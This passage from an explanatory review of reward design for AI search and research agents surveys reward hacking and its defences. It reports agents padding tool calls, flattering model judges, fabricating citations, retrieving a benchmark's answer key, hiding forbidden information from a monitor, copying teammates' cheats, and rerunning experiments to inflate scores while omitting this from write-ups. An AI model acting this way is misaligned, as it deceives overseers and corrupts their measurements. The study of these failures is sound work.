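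Gating gives the agent a reason to investigate but doesn't help it learn from failure. In the earlier example where 80% of papers are sound, an outcome reward gives the agent no reason to run its one check. Suppose an unsupported "sound" has a process score of 0.3 and a well-supported one has 0.9. With gating, the agent's expected reward is 0.24 without the check and 0.72 with it. But if all five rollouts give a wrong answer, they all get zero, including the one that found the miscoded variable. Coverage credit that doesn't depend on the answer can still reinforce that discovery.

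Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, apply a gate to a bonus for effort itself. Their agent searches the live web, reads pages and runs code, and its reward includes:

bonus = answer reward × min(0.005 × number of tool calls, 0.15)

A fully correct answer earns 0.9, plus a bonus of 0.0045 for each of the first 30 tool calls, while a wrong answer earns no bonus. If all the rollouts are fully correct and follow the rules on format and repetition, the bonus alone determines the update, much as the tiny search penalty described earlier can when rollouts otherwise tie. Training then favours the rollouts that made more calls, up to 30, whether or not those calls found anything.

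Training raised the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 51.1% to 59.8% on XBench, a set of deep-search questions, and by 3.9 and 2.1 points on two other benchmarks. It isn't clear how much of this came from the bonus, because Nong and colleagues didn't train a version without it. Some of the gain probably came from the model finishing more often, since the share of runs with a valid answer rose from 87.6% to 99.9%.

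Two other changes clearly lowered the agent's XBench accuracy. Halving the amount of text it could hold cut accuracy to 22.8%, and keeping all the old search results in view, instead of only the last five, cut it to 49.6%. The agent averaged 54.9 tool calls when old results were removed and 29.5 when they were kept, although both versions trained with the same bonus. The bonus stops growing after 30 calls, so it didn't directly reward any calls beyond that. An agent may stop early because its notes and search results have become hard to work with, which neither an outcome reward nor a search bonus would fix.

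### Charging for needless searches

Some trainers worry instead that their agents search too much. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent on an outcome reward and found that after 50 training steps it searched on nearly every question. By the end of training, about half of its searches came after it already had enough evidence. A fixed penalty for searching made things worse, because the agent also stopped making searches it needed, and training collapsed after about 250 steps.

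A better charge depends on how much searching the question requires, which the trainer has to estimate. Tang and colleagues have the current model attempt each question several times with the search tool and several times without it. The charge depends on the results:

- If at least two attempts without search are right, the model seems to know the answer, and every search reduces the reward.
- If no attempt without search is right but some with search are, only searches beyond the fewest in any correct attempt reduce the reward.
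- In all other cases, searching is free.

The penalties apply only to fully correct answers and start only once the model's accuracy has stopped improving. With both precautions, a 3B model answered 45.8% of questions correctly, using an average of 1.13 searches per question. When the penalties applied from the beginning, accuracy fell to 40.9%. The estimates also have to be updated as the model trains, because the share of questions it could answer without searching roughly doubled between steps 100 and 300. When the researchers used estimates from the untrained model throughout, accuracy was 42.8%.

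*AutoSearch* uses trial answers within a single rollout, much like those in *OASES*, to estimate how much search is needed. If the first correct trial answer comes after search number *t*, each search up to that point earns about 0.4/*t* − 0.05, and each later search loses 0.1. The searches up to that point therefore earn about 0.35 in total if one was enough and 0.25 if it took three. If no trial answer is ever right, each search earns 0.025, so that the agent keeps looking.

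With a 7B model, this method gave exactly correct answers to 48.0% of questions with an average of 1.27 searches per question, while the agent from *Search-R1* got 46.8% with 2.36. The paper also explains why one search limit can't suit every case. When the researchers made models search a fixed number of times, one search was nearly enough for simple questions, while harder ones needed up to three. On the harder questions, the 7B model did best with two searches and the 14B model with three, and further searches made their answers worse.

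Both methods treat a correct answer as a sign that the agent had enough evidence. This is reasonable when the answer is a name or a date, which an agent rarely guesses correctly, but not for a yes-or-no question such as whether a paper is flawed. If the model makes four attempts without searching and guesses at random each time, it gets at least two right 69% of the time. The rule in *SAAS* would then treat the question as one the model can answer from memory and penalize every check. Under the rule in *AutoSearch*, an agent whose first trial answer was a correct guess of "flawed" would lose reward for each further check, including the one that found the flaw. A trainer could require several correct trial answers in a row, or wait until the agent's stated confidence stops changing, but neither paper tests this.

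### Comparing the results

Most of these papers compare their method with systems from other groups, but they can report very different scores for the same system. *SAAS* and *AutoSearch* tested the same three competitors, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives average accuracy and searches per question.

| Competing system | According to Tang and colleagues | According to *AutoSearch* |
|---|---|---|
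| Search-R1 | 42.9%, 1.25 searches | 41.7%, 2.24 searches |
| StepSearch | 47.6%, 1.69 searches | 40.0%, 2.08 searches |
| HiPRAG | 49.8%, 2.19 searches | 35.9%, 1.39 searches |

HiPRAG, which rewards an agent for making only necessary searches, comes first in Tang and colleagues' paper and last in *AutoSearch*. Some of the difference in accuracy is due to the scoring, because Tang and colleagues used a language model as the judge while *AutoSearch* required an exact match. Tang and colleagues also used one more benchmark. But the scoring can't explain the difference in search counts, so the two groups must have run the systems differently. In Tang and colleagues' results, their own 7B agent is slightly less accurate than HiPRAG (48.7%) but makes fewer than half as many searches (0.97).

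Ranking the rewards by their headline gains therefore makes little sense. Comparisons within a paper are more reliable, and they mostly show a gain of two to four points over an outcome reward. *HaPRL* reports a larger gain, but for image search and partly against a weak baseline.

The gains may also shrink as models improve. In *ARBOR*, the 14B model gained about half as much as the 8B model. *OASES* beat the agent from *Search-R1* by about 20 F1 points with a 1.5B model, but only 8 with a 7B model. A larger model may already write good queries, or succeed often enough for an outcome reward to teach it to write them. None of these experiments tested a reward for evidence or better searching on a text-search agent with more than 14B parameters, and most used questions that take only a few searches to answer.

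## How can agents game rewards on their process?

Rewarding search agents for evidence can make them more accurate, but a model in training may find an easier way to earn the reward than investigating well. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on the trainer's measure but does badly at what the trainer meant to measure. Process rewards are prone to this because counting an agent's searches is much easier than judging how well it thought about the results.

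### Measured and unmeasured work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. A reward for one task draws time and attention away from the others. If a school pays teachers for their pupils' test scores, the teachers may drill the skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. If a factory pays by the item, workers may make more items of worse quality.

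As a made-up example, suppose the flaw-finding agent has ten turns, and spends each one either searching or carefully reading what it has found. With *s* searches, its chance of a correct answer is

0.5 + 0.016 × *s* × (10 − *s*)

The best split is five searches and five turns of reading. The trainer gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer plus a bonus for each search, because the log records how often the agent searched but not how well it read.

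| Bonus per search | Searches that earn the most | Turns left for reading | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 7 | 3 | 84% |
| 0.10 | 8 | 2 | 76% |
| 0.15 | 10 | 0 | 50% |

The outcome reward limits this gaming, because an agent that reads less gets fewer answers right. If the trainer couldn't score the answer, even a tiny bonus for searching would lead the agent to run ten searches and read nothing.

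In such cases, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend no bonus. In their example, a homeowner can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not the contractor's attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract in their model is a fixed wage. This assumes that people do a certain amount of work willingly and will divide their time as the employer asks. Language models may fit this assumption quite well. Earlier training has taught them to follow instructions, and a constant reward gives no updates that would undo this.

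Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that a strong reward for output can't draw time away from quality. A trainer could do this by having one agent search and another read, as in the teams that Sun and colleagues trained.

### Padding

Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the extent of this gaming in *One Policy Is Enough*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer chemistry questions with tools such as calculators and database lookups. Each question came with a list of the tool calls it required, 3.15 on average. In one version, the reward was the share of these calls that the model made, with no penalty for any others.

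After 100 training steps, this model used 98% of the necessary tools but made 18.33 calls per question. Half of those calls repeated a tool it had already used. In 97% of runs, it used up its budget without answering. When unnecessary calls also lowered the reward, the model made about three calls per question and always answered.

Evidence coverage has a similar weakness, since it measures what an agent finds but not how much effort it wastes. Huang and colleagues limited their experiment to four turns, which left little room for unnecessary steps, but a longer search would probably need a penalty for waste. Dariani and colleagues could penalize unnecessary calls only because they had a list of the necessary ones, and few research questions come with such a list.

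An agent can also earn a reward for good results without any effort. *SAGE* (2025) describes an agent that rewrites search queries and earns a reward when the new query retrieves relevant documents. The search engine was already good enough that the agent could do well by copying the original query, and it quickly learned to. The remedy was a penalty for identical queries, though an agent could avoid such a penalty by changing one word.

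### Pleasing a model judge

A language model used as a judge can grade qualities that a program can't count. The agent then learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly, which may not be what the trainer wants. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, one Qwen and one Llama, to score well with two different judges. They measured true quality with two larger judges not used in training. Between 41% and 66% of the improvement in the training judge's scores was not matched by an improvement in quality.

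One judge favoured confident details, and the other favoured displays of diligence, such as an explanation of how to look up the answer. Neither checked facts. The researchers asked the models about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist, along with ordinary factual questions.

| Model | Judge used in training | Invented details about things that don't exist | Left ordinary questions unanswered |
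|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen | Favours details | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen | Favours diligence | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | None yet | 95% | 21% |
| Llama | Favours details | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Favours diligence | 30% | 98% |

When asked about things that don't exist, the models already invented answers most of the time, so the judge that favoured details increased invention only somewhat. The other judge had a much larger effect, cutting invention sharply, but the models mostly stopped answering and instead described how someone might find out. The Llama model's share of correct answers to ordinary questions fell from 35% to 2%. Rewarding research agents for seeming careful could have a similar effect.

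These models had only one to two billion parameters. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues trained a larger model on 80 tasks with rewards they knew it could exploit. They found a pattern of reasoning they call grader sycophancy in 27% of episodes.

When a judge grades the agent's written reasoning, rewarding how that reasoning looks can make it less truthful. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues as evidence. A 2026 follow-up by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found that models can learn to hide their intentions even if training penalises only their final actions, and that the habit carries over to new tasks.

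### Reports of work that never happened

An agent that writes its own interim reports can also claim work it hasn't done, which Li and Libgober call "shirk-and-lie". Sun and colleagues' team of agents did something close to this when it stopped searching but kept writing reports. Their case shows that a report can look normal even when there was no search behind it. It doesn't show how often agents would fabricate work if they were rewarded for their reports, because the trainers hadn't rewarded the reports themselves.

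False citations are a related case, since a citation implies that the writer found a source. Naboulsi put 900 questions to 12 open models at different stages of training. The fabrication rate was 4.8% in base models, which had only learned to predict text, and 56.7% in models with further training. Asking for citations greatly increased fabrication in the further-trained models but not in the base models.

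Naboulsi also built a simple judge that looked only at surface features of the citations and never checked whether the sources existed. It preferred the further-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. A trainer who rewarded citations this way would therefore reward fabrication.

But Naboulsi concludes only that the fabrication is "possibly" reward hacking. The further-trained models may instead be better at following an instruction to provide citations. He had also predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, but it didn't. A direct test would have to change the reward during training, which he didn't do.

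### Gaming the final answer

Outcome rewards have loopholes too. *MaskSearch* (2025) tried rewarding an agent for the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in its answer. The agent learned to pad its answers with irrelevant text. When *MaskSearch* added a penalty for length, the agent listed several candidate answers instead. Using a language model to judge the answers solved the problem and raised the agent's score by 34.71 and 19.48 compared with the two word-matching rewards.

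An agent can also find the expected answer without solving the problem. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a model that recognised questions from the BrowseComp benchmark, searched for the benchmark and recovered its answer key. An outcome reward would give full credit for this. Shortcuts seem to be more common on harder problems. Naboulsi cites work by Ren and colleagues, who looked for correct answers that models had reached by invalid means, such as trying possible answers instead of deriving one. The rate rose from 2.2% on easy science and mathematics problems to 37.4% on the hardest. Their detector missed 39% of the cases experts had confirmed, so the true rates are probably higher.

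Searching for longer doesn't necessarily stop agents from gaming their rewards. *SpecBench* (2026) tracked coding agents as they searched for better solutions and compared their scores on visible tests with how well the programs actually worked. The gap never closed, and the largest gaps often grew, because a longer search gives an agent more chances to find a loophole.

Finally, an agent can make valid tool calls and earn an outcome reward for a correct answer without basing its reasoning on what the tools returned. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls this tool-call hacking. The user may wrongly assume the answer is based on the searches.

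### The safety case for supervising process

The risk of gaming is also the main safety argument against outcome rewards. Stuhlmüller and Byun made it in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* in 2022, when their organization, Ought, was building an AI research assistant called Elicit. They imagine a future system that trainers reward for results that look good. As it becomes more capable, it may find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the work, for instance by tampering with a sensor or misleading the people who check its results. They think this could, in the worst case, lead to an AI takeover.

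One proposal is to break a task into steps that people can understand, and judge each step by whether it is sensible. For a literature review, the steps might be to clarify the question, find candidate papers, discard those with serious flaws and combine the rest. People already trust some results this way. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its plan, not because they had launched many like it.

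Stuhlmüller and Byun also want developers to start rewarding process early, because they expect outcome rewards to be hard to abandon once chosen. Training a whole system on one final score nearly always improves that score, but the parts then lose the separate meanings that let people check them. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that developers therefore tend to settle on outcome-based training, as has usually happened in vision and language.

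In 2023, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* suggested that process supervision could be "both more performant and more aligned" than outcome supervision if the results from mathematics held elsewhere, though OpenAI said it didn't know whether they would. The examples of padding and judge-pleasing show that grading steps isn't safe in itself, since agents can game the steps instead of the final answer if the grader is poor.

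### Rewarding each step without later results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a stricter form of process supervision at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early step with the rewards that come later, so a model can learn to use one step to set up a trick in the next. MONA removes this link:

reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

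The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be. The flaw-finding agent would earn approval for downloading the data if the overseer expected this to be useful. It would earn nothing more for that step if the final answer turned out to be right. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only one whose steps make sense to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, with the same rewards for both methods.

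In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A judge checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned a lower reward in training, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

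The second task was to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan from the summary alone. The researchers set up the task so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, and a monitor that penalised mentions of nationality missed these hints. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

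The third was a simple grid game, which a camera ended once the agent pushed a box into a hole. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then collect the reward twice. The agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended.

These are small tests. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and the researchers told the programming model to write bad code at the start so that training had something to improve. The monitor also mattered less than it might seem. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid nationality in the tone.

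MONA reduces performance whenever the overseer wouldn't recognise the best strategy. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake. A research agent could similarly lose an unusual but valuable line of investigation. Performance also depends on the quality of the approval. In the grid game, the agent had to optimise further ahead to complete the task when approval was noisier, and optimising too far ahead brought the cheating back. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time.

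The approval also has to be independent of what happens later. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from the summary, and the hints about nationality returned. This is a problem for many of the step rewards used to train search agents. Setlur and colleagues' progress rewards and the trial answers in *OASES* both credit a step according to whether it leads a model to the right answer. That helps with credit assignment, but it keeps the link to outcomes that MONA is designed to remove. The link may do little harm if the trainer knows the right answer and the agent can't tamper with it. It is riskier when the final score comes from a judge that the agent's earlier steps can influence.

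MONA also does not prevent gaming within a single step. An agent can win approval immediately by writing a convincing report of a check it never ran, so the trainer still needs a way to catch fabrication.

### When other agents see a cheat succeed

An undetected cheat can affect more than one reward, because agents that see it may cheat too. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no honest program could pass it. The instructions told agents not to write special code to get around the test, and to report a task if it was impossible. In most of the experiments, the agents were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat.

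Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still cheated. For accepted cheats, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, but that they can learn how to pass the test even from a rejected cheat.

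Warnings worked better before the earlier cheat had been accepted. When an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test, 20% cheated if nobody had labelled the earlier cheat, compared with 82% if the record showed it as accepted. The model also mattered. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

These agents weren't being trained, so their behaviour came from what they read and not from rewards. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, against 32% for those that hadn't). When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the difference almost disappeared. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats would have lasting effects if they entered a training set. Research agents that share notes could still spread a fabricated finding or a way to satisfy the grader,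 so it makes sense to reject a cheat and also remove it from the shared record.

### Comparing the defences

**Gating**, which means rewarding the process only when the result is right, is the simplest defence. *Rufus-Air* (2026) gave its search agent a bonus for putting its answer in the right format, and the agent learned to collect it by guessing without using any tools. Removing the bonus left no part of the reward unconditional. *OpenReward* (2025) trains a judge that uses tools to check long answers, and rewards its tool use only when its verdict is right. The judge searched too much when tool use was rewarded regardless of the verdict, and too little when only the outcome was rewarded.

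A gate works poorly on yes-or-no questions. If 80% of papers are sound, an agent that always answers "sound" passes the gate 80% of the time and can pad its search to collect the bonus. Nong and colleagues combine their gated search bonus with a penalty of 0.05 for each repetition the program detects. On a fully correct answer, one repetition cancels the bonus from about 11 tool calls, but useless calls still earn the bonus if they don't repeat each other.

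**Checking reports against logs** tests an agent's claims about what it did. If the agent says it reran the analysis, a program can look for the run in the logs. This takes little enough compute to do for every report, but an agent can game it by running an analysis just to have it on record and then ignoring the output.

**Random audits**, in which a person or a stronger model examines a few rollouts closely, can catch what the log misses. Wang and colleagues tested how to use a limited number of audits. In each audited rollout, they replaced the training judge's score with the better measure of quality and penalized the model if the judge's score was much higher. They varied the chance of an audit and adjusted the penalty so that the product of the two stayed constant.

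| Chance of an audit | Relative size of the fine | Share of comparisons won against the model before this training |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones. A rational agent that cared only about its average reward would respond to both in the same way, so the difference probably comes partly from training, where a rare, huge fine lets a few rollouts dominate an update. Audits targeted at suspicious rollouts worked about as well per audit as random ones, but as the model changed, the share of rollouts they covered rose from the planned 5% to 8.2%. The model may also have learned to stay just below the threshold for an audit, though the evidence was slight. Two common remedies, penalizing length and taking the lower of two judges' scores, did worse than no audits.

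The **penalty needed to deter fabrication** depends on the chance of detection. Suppose a false report earns 0.1 if nobody catches it. If the chance of detection is 5%, the penalty has to exceed 1.9 to make lying unprofitable. At 20%, it has to exceed 0.4. A log check might raise the chance to 95%, and then the penalty only has to exceed about 0.005. Better detection allows much milder penalties, which are also easier to learn from.

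A strict penalty can also discourage honest reports. If the trainer penalises every claim that turns out wrong, an agent may stop reporting uncertain findings, much as the models trained for diligence stopped answering questions. The trainer can avoid some of this loss by reserving the severe penalty for false statements about what the agent did, such as claiming a search that isn't in the log, and scoring its conclusions with a proper scoring rule.

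## What can be rewarded when a research question has no known answer?

Most of the rewards described so far need a known correct answer, either to score the final answer or to decide which steps deserve credit. Many research questions don't have one yet. When an agent looks for a flaw in a paper, its answer is right or wrong, but the trainer might instead ask it to explain why the paper's result doesn't replicate, or to find a better method. Researchers may take years to agree on an explanation, if they ever do. A program can measure how well a new method performs, but the measurement may miss much of what matters.

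### Waiting for the truth

If the answer will eventually be known, the trainer can keep the agent's report and score it later, as with forecasts. Forecasting agents can get their rewards within a day, but research takes longer. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature up to 2025, then compared them with what researchers in the same four fields published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches.

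A trainer could reward proposals for matching later work. The model would then learn to predict what researchers will do, which is not quite the same as learning what they should do. In principle, this would penalise a good idea that everyone else had missed. In blinded reviews for *IdeaTaste*, however, experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, so probably few of those ideas were good ones that researchers had missed.

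Citations and conference acceptance also arrive late, and both are poor measures of quality. *TastyBench* tested whether models can predict how quickly a paper collects citations. The models did badly, but the write-up also suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of a project's value. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. An agent rewarded for acceptance would need to write a great many papers before training could separate the effect of good research habits from luck.

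### When a better score hides a worse result

In some research, the trainer can compute a score immediately, but the score covers only part of the goal. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) gives an example from ecology. An agent tried to improve the part of a global vegetation model that predicts how much land burns. It could use inputs such as dryness, rainfall and temperature, but could not write rules for particular regions. The original formula predicted too much fire in several places that rarely burn. A change that lowers those predictions can also lower them in northern forests, which do burn.

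In the clearest case, the agent produced two similar formulas with overall scores of 0.6774 and 0.6767, a difference well within the noise. The higher-scoring formula made predictions for the northern forests much worse, lowering the score there by 0.086, while the other lowered it by 0.004. An overall average can easily hide such a loss. If two regions out of 50 each lose 0.086, a gain of 0.004 in each of the other 48 more than offsets the loss.

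Srinivasan and Paragiri compared three ways of running the agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The first was a demanding prompt that already required regional checks. The second added a paragraph encouraging the agent to borrow mechanisms from other fields. The third put the agent under a separate program that monitored the run and audited each serious candidate. The audit checked where a formula helped, where it did harm, and how those places differed. It could then classify the formula as, for example, a sound improvement, a trade-off, or a failure that usefully ruled out a direction. A judge model, also GPT-5.5, advised the program, which could reject the agent's choice or send the agent back to work.

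With either prompt alone, the agent tended to stop after one shallow pass, as soon as it had a formula it could defend. The monitoring program twice made it continue. In one of those runs, the extra searching didn't produce a better model, and the agent kept its original formula.

The evidence for the audit is thin. It comes mainly from one run that met all the program's requirements, with support from others. Srinivasan and Paragiri don't say how many runs there were in total or how often the audit changes the result, and one of the strongest formulas came from a run without the audit. They didn't train the agent on the audit's verdicts. A trainer who did could give credit for a failure that rules something out, which a reward for improvement alone never does. But failing is easy, so the trainer would have to check that the agent had tested the idea fairly.

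### Research with a measurable goal

Agents have done well on research problems that good benchmarks can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten faults in small language models, such as deception, revealing private information and agreeing with users who are wrong. For each fault, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score.

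The score combined three to five benchmarks so that one weak result would lower the total sharply. For each benchmark, a program measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which falls to zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third, the ordinary average is 54% but the geometric mean is only 19%. A similar score across regions would have helped with the fire model, though only for regions that somebody had thought to measure separately.

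The agents' top methods improved on the original model for all ten faults, even on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven faults for which human researchers had also proposed methods, the agents beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison somewhat favours the agents, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test or revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores. Using several benchmarks was important, because methods that agents developed against a single benchmark didn't generalise.

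Chen and colleagues also required the agent to write a short paper describing its method and the reasons for it before seeing any result. The agent couldn't change the paper afterwards, and therefore couldn't invent a rationale after seeing the score. A monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. This check didn't require knowing whether the method would work.

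Even so, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and others hid a step that broke the rules. The agents used the scores to make choices within a run but were not trained on them. Training on the same scores might make such cheating more common.

### Research that needs a new idea

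A measurable goal helps less when reaching it requires a real discovery. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a test in which two models each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training language models. The test compared their methods with SDPO, a recent human method that neither model had seen. The method from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. The method from Anthropic's Fable 5 didn't improve performance.

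Both models made their results look better than they were by rerunning nearly identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. Their working notes show they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

An agent can raise its score a lot by repeating an experiment and reporting only the best result. If chance variation between runs has a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will average about 1.5 points too high. A trainer who rewards the best score an agent submits is therefore partly rewarding reruns. It would be safer to have the agent choose one method, then rerun it with new random seeds and reward only the new result.

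Epoch AI also tried newer models whose training data probably covered SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO without disclosing this, but still didn't fully solve the task. This is a problem for training agents on past discoveries. The answers are available without a long wait, but agents may be rewarded for remembering them.

Kirgis and colleagues removed the score. They took research questions from two unpublished papers, one about the personas language models adopt and one about detecting when data has changed. Agents had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing to write a paper on each question. Researchers who worked on the original papers then reviewed the results. The five runs were two pilots, two main runs with Opus 4.8, and a repeat of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol.

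The reviewers scored the two papers from the main runs at 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had managed all the engineering and started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the researchers' own, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

Both main runs ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent, although the instructions encouraged the agents to use it. One agent declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewing model had rejected the paper again. The agents weren't rewarded for saving money, so the economic explanation for stopping early doesn't fit well. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out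 hypotheses, and had little left to properly test the one it chose.

Unlike the models in Epoch AI's test, these agents reported their negative results honestly. The task may explain this, since a paper can report a failure, but an agent searching for a higher score succeeds only by finding one. Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Stronger models have appeared since, but when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on Epoch AI's own tasks, none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

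### Grading research with a rubric

When there is no score to improve, the trainer can list what good work should contain. A judge model reads the agent's report or plan and decides which criteria it meets. The simplest reward is then:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

If the question is why a result doesn't replicate, the grading criteria might include whether the agent reran the original analysis, tested a rival explanation and stated what evidence would change its conclusion. Reports can then earn different rewards even if nobody knows the right explanation, and the agent can learn from those differences.

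Experts can write good criteria when they already know how the work turned out. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gives the example of PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents replicate a published paper and are graded on a rubric written with the paper's authors. For a new question, an expert has to decide what a good investigation would include before anyone has done one.

Models can write criteria more cheaply, but they need some way to identify the ones that matter. *ARBOR* selected its criteria by comparing them with known answers, which an open question doesn't have. Its general criteria for searching might carry over to open questions, but the experiment didn't test this. Rewarding an agent for finding useful web pages, as *Dr.Credit* does, can teach it to gather relevant material. However, a report can cover every item in a rubric and still reach a conclusion that doesn't follow from its evidence.

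How a rubric weights its criteria also matters. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers noticed many of the same problems as the human experts, including the hand-picked data that the experts considered most damaging. But the reviewers listed these alongside many minor complaints, and the agents mostly addressed the minor ones or added caveats. A rubric with ten equally weighted criteria would have a similar flaw, because a paper whose data can't support its conclusion could fail only that criterion and still score 0.9. The trainer could instead give no reward to any paper that fails it.

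A judge that reads only the report can't tell whether the agent did the work. *Into the Unknown* warns that a paper can seem sound even if nobody ran the experiments as described, so a judge using a rubric also needs the agent's code and logs.

### How well do models judge research?

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents whose reviewing model never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The human experts agreed with it, but both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable judge of research could drive rapid progress through reinforcement learning, and that their experiment can't show whether one exists.

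In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judges more directly. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write proposals for AI safety research. Four experienced researchers scored each set, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. On these pairs, another researcher's scores agree with the recorded preference an estimated 77% of the time.

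The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 may be little better than chance. Almost all the other models were also close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of agents. So doing well on those tests doesn't seem to make a model a good judge of research.

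Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different prompts. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same prompt, models pay too much attention to how closely each proposal fits the prompt. This is a problem for training with GRPO, which ranks rollouts against others for the same question.

People found the task hard too. Estimated agreement between researchers was only 53% before the discussions and the filtering. The 77% figure applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because people were likely to agree on them, so a trainer who collected ordinary ratings would get much noisier labels. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. Judges that could search the literature or run a small experiment might do better. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and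 colleagues, 2026) has a larger set of labels, covering 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, but its soundness ratings come from ordinary reviewers, who may disagree as much as the NeurIPS committees did.

An unreliable judge can still be useful if its mistakes are random. If a judge picks the better of two proposals 60% of the time, with independent errors, the majority of 25 judgements is right about 85% of the time. Asking the same model 25 times doesn't help if it makes the same mistake each time. Training on its judgements then teaches the agent to produce whatever the judge wrongly scores higher, as happened with the judges that favoured confident details or displays of diligence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers the worst case for safety research, where neither people nor AI systems notice a systematic error and developers wrongly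 conclude that a system is safe.

### Turning a report into claims that can be scored

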